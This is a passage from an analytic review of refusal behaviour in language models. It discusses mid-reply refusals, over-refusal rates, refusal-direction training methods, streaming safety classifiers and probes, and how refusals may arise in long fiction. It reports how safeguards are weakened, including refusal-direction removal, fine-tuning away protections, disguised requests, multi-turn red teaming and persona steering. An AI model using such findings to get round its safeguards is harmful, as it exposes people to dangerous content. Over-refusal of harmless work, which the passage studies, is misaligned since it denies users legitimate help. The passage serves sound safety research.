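The last column also qualifies the finding that refusal depends on one direction. That finding describes models with the usual training. Different training can spread refusal over other signals, but it does not always succeed. After DeepRefusal, Llama 2 7B still gave harmful answers 36.9% of the time with the direction removed.

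Random removal also increases over-refusal. With harmful openings but no random removal, Llama 3 refused 20% of harmless test prompts. It refused 28.5% at the 50% setting and 49.5% when the software removed the direction everywhere, even though the training data included 500 prompts meant to limit over-refusal. The model's score for conversation quality also dropped, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

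### Raising the harm and refusal signals together

Chua and colleagues found that some disguised requests showed little sign of harm in the prompt but had a harm signal in the reply. Their training method, HARC, aims to make a refusal signal accompany the harm signal in both the prompt and the reply.

Let h be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last instruction token, and let f be the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the header. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

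max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − f)

Once a similarity reaches the margin of 0.5, its loss term is zero and training stops raising it. For a harmful prompt with h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so only the refusal signal has to rise. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, h) + max(0, f), so training lowers any positive similarity towards zero.

A second copy of the loss uses the directions from replies and the average activation over the first 32 reply tokens. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and a further one penalises any change in its predictions on harmless prompts. The method applies the signal losses at two to four layers and recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training shifts them.

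The loss that Chua and colleagues describe as coupling the two signals has no term in which one depends on the other. It raises both signals on harmful examples and lowers both on harmless ones. This may well link them, and the two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but the loss would be just as low if the signals rose independently.

They included the reply because the prompt loss can do little for disguised requests that produce neither signal in the prompt. To test this, they trained versions with and without each part. The harm score in the table is a judge's rating of the reply, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over three kinds of disguised request. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest prompts the model refuses.

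| Training | Harm score, Llama 3.1 8B | Harm score, Qwen 2.5 7B | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.492 | 0.631 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| no signal losses | 0.233 | 0.400 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| prompt loss | 0.120 | 0.147 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| reply loss | 0.113 | 0.217 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| both losses | 0.120 | 0.173 | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Training with the prompt loss alone reduces harmful answers as much as training with both losses, and slightly more in Qwen. Using both did no better even on requests hidden in code, which were the main reason for adding the reply loss. The clearest gain from using both is lower over-refusal. The argument that the prompt loss isn't enough is reasonable, but these results support it only for reducing over-refusal.

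On the full set of four kinds of disguised request, the complete method cut the harm score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen, reductions by factors of 4.67 and 4.75. It also worked on larger models, lowering the score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen 2.5 72B. However, the method reduced over-refusal only in the smaller models. In the larger ones, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 6.5% for Llama and from 0.4% to 3.5% for Qwen, and on a second test Qwen's rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The protection is also fragile, since fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 160 harmful examples removed it.

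Chua and colleagues rated complete replies and did not report where the refusals began. The method probably adds refusals within the first sentence or two, since the refusals in the training data start at the first word and the reply loss covers only 32 tokens.

### Copying the safety judgement into the decision to answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, link the judgement and the decision more literally. At each attention or MLP step they use linear classifiers to find a direction b that separates harmless from harmful requests and a direction a that separates requests the model answers from those it refuses. The two are nearly at right angles. They then replace the step's output weights W with new weights W′ so that, for every input x,

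x W′ a = s (x W b)

where s corrects for the different spread of the two readings. The smallest change that achieves this is

W′ = W + (s W b − W a) aᵀ

The calculation gives the new weights directly, without gradual training.

Suppose a step's output has two entries, the answer reading and the safety reading, and s is 1. The new weights keep the safety reading and replace the answer reading with a copy of it. If a request registers as harmful but the output is (3, −2), which favours answering, the new weights change the output to (−2, −2), which favours refusal. If the model was going to refuse a harmless request, with an output of (−1, 4), the output becomes (4, 4), which favours answering.

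Changing one step alters the inputs to later ones, so the researchers repeat the procedure up to 30 times. On test sets chosen for difficulty, harmful answers fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points and wrongful refusals by 22 across 12 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models kept about 96% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Lowering both kinds of error is an advantage over steering along a single refusal direction, which usually reduces one by increasing the other.

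The method also copies any mistake in the safety judgement, so if a disguised request registers as harmless, the new weights push the model towards answering it. Because both directions come from users' requests, the method mainly changes the decision at the start. The new weights also act on reply tokens, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test whether harmful text in a reply then triggers a refusal. They consider reasoning models a difficult case because the readings would have to come after the reasoning, which varies from one attempt to the next.

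### Checking the reply at intervals

Training is not the only way to produce a late refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues turned their finding about inserted headers into a procedure called Any-Depth Alignment, which leaves the model's parameters alone:

1. The model writes 100 tokens in the normal way.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds a new assistant header to it.
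3. In the look-ahead version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the software searches them for a refusal. In the probe version, a linear probe reads the activation at one header token.
4. If the check finds a refusal or harm, the software ends the reply. In the look-ahead version, the user sees the refusal that the model has just written.
5. Otherwise the software discards the copy, and the model carries on from the original text as if nothing had happened.

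The table compares the look-ahead version with recovery training in Gemma 2 9B, after 500 tokens of a harmful reply.

| Source of requests | Refused after recovery training | Refused with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 58.1% | 90.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 56.0% | 85.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 47.0% | 79.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 61.3% | 93.6% |

The probe version stopped at least 99.7% of the same replies. Look-ahead depends on the model's tendency to refuse after a header, so it works less well on weakly trained models such as the distilled DeepSeek model, where the probe still caught nearly everything. Look-ahead does work on at least one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, which refused more than 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens with an inserted header.

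A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory because it reuses attention results that are already stored. A separate safety model of about the same size needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to process a 10,000-token reply. Look-ahead requires more computation than the probe because it can generate 20 extra tokens for every 100.

On XSTest, look-ahead raised false alarms on 6.2% of prompts and the probe on 0.4%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the highest rates were 0.6% for look-ahead and 1.8% for the probe. These figures count only alarms from the checks. The unmodified Gemma already refused 14.0% of the XSTest prompts, and adding checks doesn't prevent those refusals.

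Long replies also go through more checks. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the 20 checks in a 2,000-token story would stop 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of harmless stories. The real figure would probably be lower because checks on the same story share most of their text, but tests on short benchmark answers may still underestimate how often the checks stop harmless long replies.

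The interval also means that a stop can fall in the middle of a sentence, after up to 100 tokens of harmful text have reached the user. Waiting for the end of the sentence would look less abrupt but let more text through.

### An adjustable decision before the first word

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) place the decision whether to refuse before the first word of the reply. They add a special token meaning "refuse" or "respond" to the front of every training reply. After fine-tuning, the model gives the refuse token a probability, and the software inserts that token if the probability is above a threshold. If the probability is 0.3, the model answers at a threshold of 0.5 and refuses at a threshold of 0.2. Developers can therefore adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it.

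The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on a data set with five kinds of request that a model should decline, including unsafe, incomplete and unsupported ones. They used a separate token for each kind, so they could reduce one kind of refusal while leaving the others on. Joad and colleagues could not get this selective control through steering, since all eleven of their directions raised refusals in general.

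A lower threshold makes the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of those it should answer. Adding harmless examples that closely resemble the refused ones improved this trade-off, even with one such example for every ten refusals. Wrongly answering is not always better than wrongly refusing. In one illustration, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, a novel by H. G. Wells. The model corrects the mistake at a low threshold but invents a date at a high one.

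The method makes refusal even more of a single early decision, because the token depends only on the request and nothing later in the reply can affect it. In training, replies that begin with the respond token are normally complete answers, so the token might make later refusals rarer, though Jain and colleagues did not test this.

### Why one model stops and another carries on

Suppose two models detect harm equally well and are both asked for a story about a burglar. One was trained only on refusals that come right after the assistant header, so nothing in its training connects a harmful passage in its own reply with an apology. The other was also trained on recovery examples, in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, so it can refuse partway through the story after describing in detail how to force a door. The two models would score similarly on a test of plainly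 harmful requests, because both refuse those at the first word.

How developers build recovery examples could affect what a late refusal looks like. Qi and colleagues cut harmful answers at random tokens, which teaches a model to break off anywhere, even inside a sentence. Cutting only at sentence or paragraph breaks would probably teach it to stop at those breaks instead. The burglar apology opens a paragraph, which is consistent with that kind of training, but also with a model that is more likely to change course at a break however its examples were cut.

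The order of training matters too. Gemma lost most of its ability to recover after 50 steps of training on everyday instructions. Two products built on the same recovery-trained model could therefore behave differently if one company released it unchanged and another fine-tuned it first. For example, training a model to finish long stories smoothly may unintentionally weaken late refusals.

Makers of large commercial models do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which of these explanations applies to a particular refusal. The visible text may not be enough to tell either. With look-ahead, software inserts a header that the user never sees, and this can lead a model to apologize in its own words when it would never have stopped by itself.

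## Stops imposed by a separate classifier

Companies that offer large commercial models often run a streaming classifier, a separate system that checks a reply while the model writes it and can cut the reply off. If one had stopped the burglar story, the fifth paragraph might have ended at "The door gave way and he", with no apology or explanation in the text.

### Three kinds of refusal in the Claude API

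Developers use Claude through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways the API can return a refusal.

| Source of the refusal | What the developer's software receives | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming classifier | a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | whatever the model had written so far, or nothing |
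| Input and copyright checks | an error with the code 400 | an error message |
| The model itself | an ordinary response | a refusal in the model's own words |

Every successful response has a stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives "end_turn" for a reply the model finished, "max_tokens" for one that reached the developer's length limit, and "refusal" for one a safety classifier stopped. A refusal the model writes itself should therefore have the stop reason "end_turn", even if the model begins a story and then declines to continue it.

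A classifier refusal usually comes with a policy category, though that field can be empty. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyberattacks, biology, building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. A burglary story would presumably fall under "other harms", if a classifier stopped it at all.

The classifier can stop a reply before the first word or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text. Resending the request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, so developers can have a second model take over. In a streamed reply, the second model continues from the unfinished text, and a marker in the data shows where the change happened. If the software waits for the complete reply, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

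People who use Anthropic's own apps see less of this. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the apps normally send a blocked request to a less capable model, show a notice, and label the answer with that model's name. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses. The checks also cover files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a stop.

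Some checks concern copyright rather than harm. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that this error generally comes from efforts to keep Claude from reproducing existing texts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding tool, describes an output filter that can stop a reply already under way. A story could therefore break off because it had started to repeat a published novel.

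### A score at every token

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", written rules from which the company generates training examples.

The first stage is a linear probe that scores every token, using the activations of all the model's layers joined into one list. A higher score means harm is more likely. The model has already computed these activations to write, so scoring takes almost no extra computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

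During training, the researchers smooth the scores by averaging them over 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the spike has little effect. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

The training labels create another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score a reply before it is complete. Two exchanges may share the same harmless opening and differ only later, when one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token. With sₜ as the averaged score at token t, the weight is

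aₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ)

where the sum covers all the scored tokens u in the exchange. A token with a high score gets most of the weight.

For example, suppose a reply has only four scores, −3, −3, −3 and 3. If the exchange is labeled "harmful", the unweighted average loss is 2.30, nearly all of it from the first three tokens, so training would push their scores up. The weighted loss is only 0.07, so the probe can still score the opening as harmless. If the label is "harmless", the last score is a false alarm, and weighting raises the loss from 0.80 to 3.03. This heavy penalty suits a streaming system, where a single false alarm can end the reply.

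### What happens after the probe raises an alarm

A high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads both the request and the reply. Whether the reply stops depends on a combined score, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a cutoff of zero the reply would continue.

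Anthropic ran this system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. In the table, a serious weakness is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
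|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% more computation.

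The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last rate comes from one weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system were only as robust as the design in the row above, testers would have found at most one weakness about 48% of the time. The 0.05% false-alarm figure may include refusals of harmful queries, because the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries and compares it with 0.38% for the first published system, but two of the earlier designs in the table refused a smaller share.

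The researchers also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set its cutoff so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attempts still succeeded. They counted an attempt as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, even at the end, which they acknowledge may understate the success rate. The result also doesn't show how early the probe would stop a reply. The probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

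Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output. Chua and colleagues' results only partly support this, because some disguised requests showed little sign of harm until the model was answering. This is a good reason for the classifier to keep scoring throughout the reply.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They examined how prompt length affects detection by training mostly on short prompts and then testing on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request could sit among large amounts of ordinary code.

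A probe must combine its token scores into one number, and the choice of method matters greatly. A simple probe takes the mean. An attention probe takes a weighted mean, with weights that depend on the activations. MultiMax, a design from this study, has several sets of scoring weights and adds up the highest token score from each. For further work, the researchers chose a rolling version of the attention probe, which takes attention-weighted means over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

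| How the probe combines scores | Long harmful prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax (three versions) | 0% to 0.4% | 7.8% to 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token weighted mean | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the token scores hides a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 5 and the other 899,950 tokens score −1. The mean is −0.9997, compared with −1 without the request.

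Taking the highest score avoids this but lets any single token cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A short window is a compromise, since a high score has to persist for several tokens to raise an alarm.

On long inputs, the attention probe missed most of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms in the paper's results, although the paper's text says it raised too many. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts fixed the misses but took 22 times the training resources.

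On short prompts, the chosen probe missed 8.6% of harmful requests and flagged 0.7% of ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, also missed 8.6% but flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests, at more than 10,000 times the cost. When the researchers sent Gemini only the prompts with the least certain probe scores, about 8% of the total, the overall error was lower than with either method alone.

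Kramár and colleagues set each cutoff by counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their work helped Google put such probes into its Gemini products. They studied only what users send to the model, so their results don't show how well a probe would time a stop within a reply.

### The same kind of signal with a different trigger

These probes and the model's own refusals depend on the same activations. When a model itself refuses partway through a reply, it tends to do so at a sentence break, but the software stops a reply whenever the classifier's score passes a threshold, which can happen mid-sentence.

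If the scores change from −2 to 2 in the middle of a sentence, the 16-token average passes zero at the ninth new token, whatever the grammar at that point. The second classifier may add a short delay. Without the stop, the model might have continued for many more paragraphs, as Gemma 2 did when Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave it long harmful replies that a probe could easily detect.

It isn't known whether the weights in Anthropic's probe resemble the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found. The probe learned from another classifier's labels, and that classifier had learned from the company's written rules. The probe can therefore flag text that the model has no tendency to refuse.

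Engineers can also change which requests trigger a stop without retraining the model that writes the answers. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked the newly released Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. That August, a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

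Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that users experience this as the model refusing. The margin also differs between models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, questions about virology can trigger a switch to another model on Claude Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5.

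### Telling the two apart

A few signs help to distinguish a classifier stop from a refusal that the model wrote:

- A reply that breaks off inside a sentence, without an apology, points to a classifier or a technical fault.
- The stop reason "refusal" identifies a classifier, while "end_turn" after an apology points to the model.
- A notice about a change of model or a paused conversation points to a classifier.
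- An apology that follows a complete sentence and refers to details of the story points to the model.

The first sign is the least reliable. If an app hides the stop reason, a classifier stop can look exactly like a dropped connection or a length limit. A classifier can also happen to stop a reply at the end of a sentence.

Apologies can also be misleading. An apology may come from the app, since Anthropic advises developers to write their own friendly messages for classifier refusals. If a second model takes over a stopped story, it could also decline in its own words. Unless the app shows the change, the user would see a single reply that complied and then refused. An apology prompted by an inserted header is another mixed case.

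A user who sees only the text "I'm sorry, but I can't continue this story" could not tell whether it came from the model in the burglar example or from the app. The sentence opens a paragraph and mentions the story, which suggests that the model wrote it, but an app for writing fiction could use the same sentence as its stock message.

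## What the findings predict for long stories

Most experiments on refusal use a short request or a reply that is harmful from its first words. In a long story, a harmless request can lead to text that becomes sensitive gradually over thousands of tokens. No study seems to have tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals through long fiction, so predictions about stories are inferences from other kinds of text. Studies of role-play, picture stories and long conversations give some indirect evidence.

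### A chapter that drifts

Suppose a user asks for a thriller chapter in which Mara, an engineer at a water plant, works a night shift with a new colleague. The chapter opens with a faulty gauge and bad coffee. Two pages later, Mara finds the colleague in a locked room, and he begins to explain how he will tamper with the water supply. A row of asterisks ends the scene. The reply reaches its length limit, and the user types "please continue".

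| Point in the chapter | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Supporting finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the request | low | low | Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests cluster together here |
| First word of the reply | low | low | answered requests cluster together at the end of the header |
| The colleague's explanation | rises | may rise with it | Chua and colleagues found a harm signal in replies to reworded requests |
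| Row of asterisks | little change | little change, but a refusal now fits the grammar | Claude 3.5 Haiku refused after a full stop |
| "Please continue" and the new header | high and easier to read | may rise sharply | Zhang and colleagues restored refusals with an inserted header |

The rise during the colleague's explanation is the least certain part, because Chua and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, not speeches by fictional characters. If other models resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose "harmful request" features respond mostly to what users ask for, the explanation could activate features for sabotage without activating the ones that lead to refusal. A probe for harmful topics would then give a high reading while the model kept writing.

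The same speech could also raise the refusal signal more in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B, because Qwen's harmfulness and refusal directions for replies overlap more.

### Breaks, new turns and repeated refusals

If this account is right, refusals in stories should occur mostly at breaks in the text. This is partly trivial, since "I'm sorry" can hardly start in the middle of a sentence. A more specific prediction is that refusals are more common at scene breaks than at ordinary full stops after equally sensitive text, because a new scene can begin in many ways. This could easily be false, because a row of asterisks in published fiction almost always leads to another scene, so the model may be just as likely to continue the story there as at a full stop.

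A new turn should matter more than a break because it adds an assistant header, which was enough to restore most refusals in Gemma 2 9B. Zhang and colleagues also tested asking the model whether the reply it had just written was harmful. This caught 95% to 99% of Gemma's harmful replies, but it also wrongly flagged 20.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 6.2% for the header alone. "Please continue" doesn't ask for a judgement, so its effect is probably closer to that of the header. In the same study, probes on the header still worked 2,500 tokens into a reply, about the length of a short chapter.

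A model may therefore refuse to continue text it has just written. This can happen without any change in how the model represents the old text, though it looks inconsistent to the user. The new header is the first place since the original request where training has taught the model to choose between answering and refusing. There, the model can attend to the colleague's whole speech, which had not been written at the first header.

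Researchers could test this by cutting the same chapter at many points and comparing two versions at each cut. In one, the model continues its reply. In the other, the reply ends at the cut and a "please continue" message follows. More refusals in the second version would support the prediction, provided that the same message causes few refusals after a harmless chapter. Resampling the chapter sentence by sentence, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with written reasoning, would show where the chance of refusal changes.

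Once a model begins to refuse, it should tend to continue, because the words already written make further refusal more likely. This may also hold across turns, since an earlier refusal stays in the text and can influence later replies. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attempts to obtain harmful text over five turns succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in 6.6% of those where the model refused the first message. However, the first messages that models refused may have been more openly harmful, which would also make later refusals more likely.

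### How small chances add up

A long story gives a model many opportunities to refuse. Suppose a chapter has 150 sentences and the chance of a refusal is 0.5% at the end of each, whatever came before. The chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

or 53%. For a text of ten sentences it would be 5%, and for fifty sentences 22%. The 0.5% is an assumption and is probably too high for some models. After long harmful openings, Gemma refused within 50 tokens, or about two or three sentences, at most 1.3% of the time, and most of Mara's chapter is harmless.

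The rate also can't be constant, because most of the chapter contains nothing to refuse. Suppose the chance of refusal is 0.01% at each of 140 sentence ends and 7.4% at each of the ten in the colleague's speech, which keeps the average at about 0.5%. The chance of at least one refusal is then 54%, almost the same as before, but nearly all the refusals occur in the speech.

Differences between stories matter more for the total share that end in a refusal. Suppose one story in ten has a 5% chance of refusal at every sentence end, and the other nine have no chance. The average chance per sentence end is still 0.5%, but only about 10% of stories end in a refusal, compared with 53% if every story had the same 0.5% chance.

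Refusals seem to be much less stable for some prompts than for others. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at a high temperature. On average, 8.1% of the samples were not coherent refusals. If every sample had the same independent chance of this, 57% of prompts would have at least one such sample. But only 14.5% to 38.2% of prompts, depending on the model, had at least one coherent reply that did not refuse. Garbled samples may explain part of the gap, since they count in the 8.1% but not in the later figures. Differences in stability between prompts would explain the rest.

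Refusals become rarer as a harmful opening gets longer, so a model that finishes the colleague's speech without refusing may be less likely to refuse at the full stops that follow.

### Evidence from stories and long conversations

In studies of creative requests, refusals mostly come at the start. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", even after several attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude's refusal label suggests that a classifier, not the model, blocked the four prompts.

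*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a difficult set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for 73.7% of the over-refusals. A study that counted refusals of stories without separating classifier blocks from model refusals would reveal little about the model's own signals.

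Counting stock refusal openings can also give the wrong refusal rate. In the same study, a search for these openings put Opus 5's refusal rate at 7.0%, while judges who assessed the replies put it at 11.5%, because the model often refuses conversationally. For GPT-5 mini, the search found 32.8% and the judges 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, which counts against the prediction that a refusal, once begun, will continue.

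*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) comes closest to testing a drifting story, though it used pictures. Researchers asked five image models to draw stories over several turns, with a hateful meaning that emerged only as the story developed. Generation failed only 2.2% to 6.2% of the time. Otherwise, the models completed 80.4% to 99.0% of the hateful stories, and the lowest rates came from models that garbled Chinese text in the pictures.

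New turns evidently did not lead these models to refuse. They may have assessed each panel separately, or missed the meaning of the whole sequence. Image models may also process conversations differently from text models, so the result is only modest evidence against the prediction about new turns. It does suggest that reassessing a story at a new turn won't lead a model to refuse if it doesn't connect the story's parts.

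The evidence from text conversations is mixed. *SAGE* (2025), a safety-testing framework, measured refusals in conversations meant to draw out harmful replies. The table compares its results for limits of five and seven turns with the figure expected if every turn had the same, independent chance of refusal. The prediction assumes that the refusal rate is the share of conversations with at least one refusal.

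| Models | Refusal rate, 5 turns | Refusal rate, 7 turns | Predicted, 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49.7% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 19.7% | 18.8% |
| Mistral | 15.4% | 15.5% | 20.9% |

Three of the four results are close to the prediction, but Mistral's rate barely rises. Two extra turns are too few to show whether the chance per turn stays constant in a long conversation.

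Models can also refuse more often as a harmless conversation goes on. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested 30 scenarios with 20 harmless prompts each. The share of prompts that DeepSeek-R1 answered fully fell from 70% to 56% as the number of turns increased. But removing the earlier conversation generally lowered compliance, so the build-up of text may not be the cause. Later prompts might be harder to recognise as harmless.

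By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent difference in refusal between single-turn and multi-turn tests when eight models used software tools on harmful tasks. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test and four in the single-turn test, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points. The tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

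### When the story softens instead

A model can remove sensitive content without refusing. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced their careful manipulation with insults and threats.

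Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but their evidence is indirect. They did not compare models with and without safety training, and two models from other companies scored lower on villains than the Claude models they describe as highly aligned. The penalties for individual traits don't clearly fit the explanation either. Among villains, "loyal" characters had a higher average penalty (3.74) than "manipulative" ones (3.39), although there were only 23 of them.

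Softening can also be deliberate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, often by giving a partial answer without usable detail instead of refusing. A model trained this way might have Mara's colleague boast about his plan without explaining it. The harmfulness signal could then fall again before it led to a refusal, and the user would get a complete chapter in which the plan stays vague.

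Changes of tone are another sign of softening. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of models as writing partners, annotators largely agreed on when a model had forced a text into a more neutral tone. Moralising was more common in harmless content than in sensitive content, so it doesn't reliably show that a model has detected harm. A study of long stories would need to count refusals and also score each scene for lost detail.

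### Personas, instructions and length

The character a model adopts may also change during a story. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that separates a model's usual assistant character from roles such as a hermit or a ghost. The researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, using three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models drifted far from the assistant character in conversations about emotional problems and about AI itself, but only slightly when helping with writing, although requests for a particular authorial voice tended to cause drift.

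Models that were further from the assistant persona after the first turn tended to give more harmful answers in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Drift should therefore make refusals rarer as a story goes on. But the latest user message largely determined the model's position along the axis, so a plain "please continue" might move the model back towards the assistant and give it another reason to refuse at new turns. Comparing that message with a bare inserted header would help to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the new turn itself.

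Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant persona. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56% of the steered replies were incoherent or incomplete. The persona and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only −0.18, so the steering is less likely to have worked by simply cancelling the refusal direction.

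Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts in late layers, after the refusal signal has formed. They found that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect. But they had added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there just undid the steering, and removing it at layer 18 was too early to undo it. In a more informative test, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought them back to 65.5%. The steering was strong, so a narrator's voice in an ordinary story may have a much smaller effect.

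System instructions could explain why a model finishes a chapter in one app but refuses partway through the same chapter in another. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to take on various personas while performing ordinary language tasks. When the task was to judge whether text was offensive, false refusals ranged from 0% to 87% across models. An unchanging instruction can't by itself explain why a refusal comes at a particular point, but it may matter only when the story reaches something the instruction forbids, such as a crime in an app for children.

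The amount of text in a conversation can also change refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks involving software tools and padded them with as many as 200,000 tokens of other text. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Under the same condition, Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only halved according to its results section.

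Some of those refusals may have little to do with safety, since GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also halved. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar rise in a different kind of refusal. When a question contained a false premise, Claude Haiku never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens but declined 89.6% of the time at 128,000.

Hadeliya and colleagues also found that a small share of refusals came after the model had used at least one tool. This share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok. These refusals resemble a story that stops partway through, but a tool's result usually starts a new model turn, so that turn's header may have contributed.

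Mara's chapter is only a few thousand tokens long, so these results apply more to a novel written in one conversation than to a single chapter. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers could place the colleague's speech, with the same wording, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens into otherwise harmless stories. If length matters by itself, the refusal rate should change with the speech's position.
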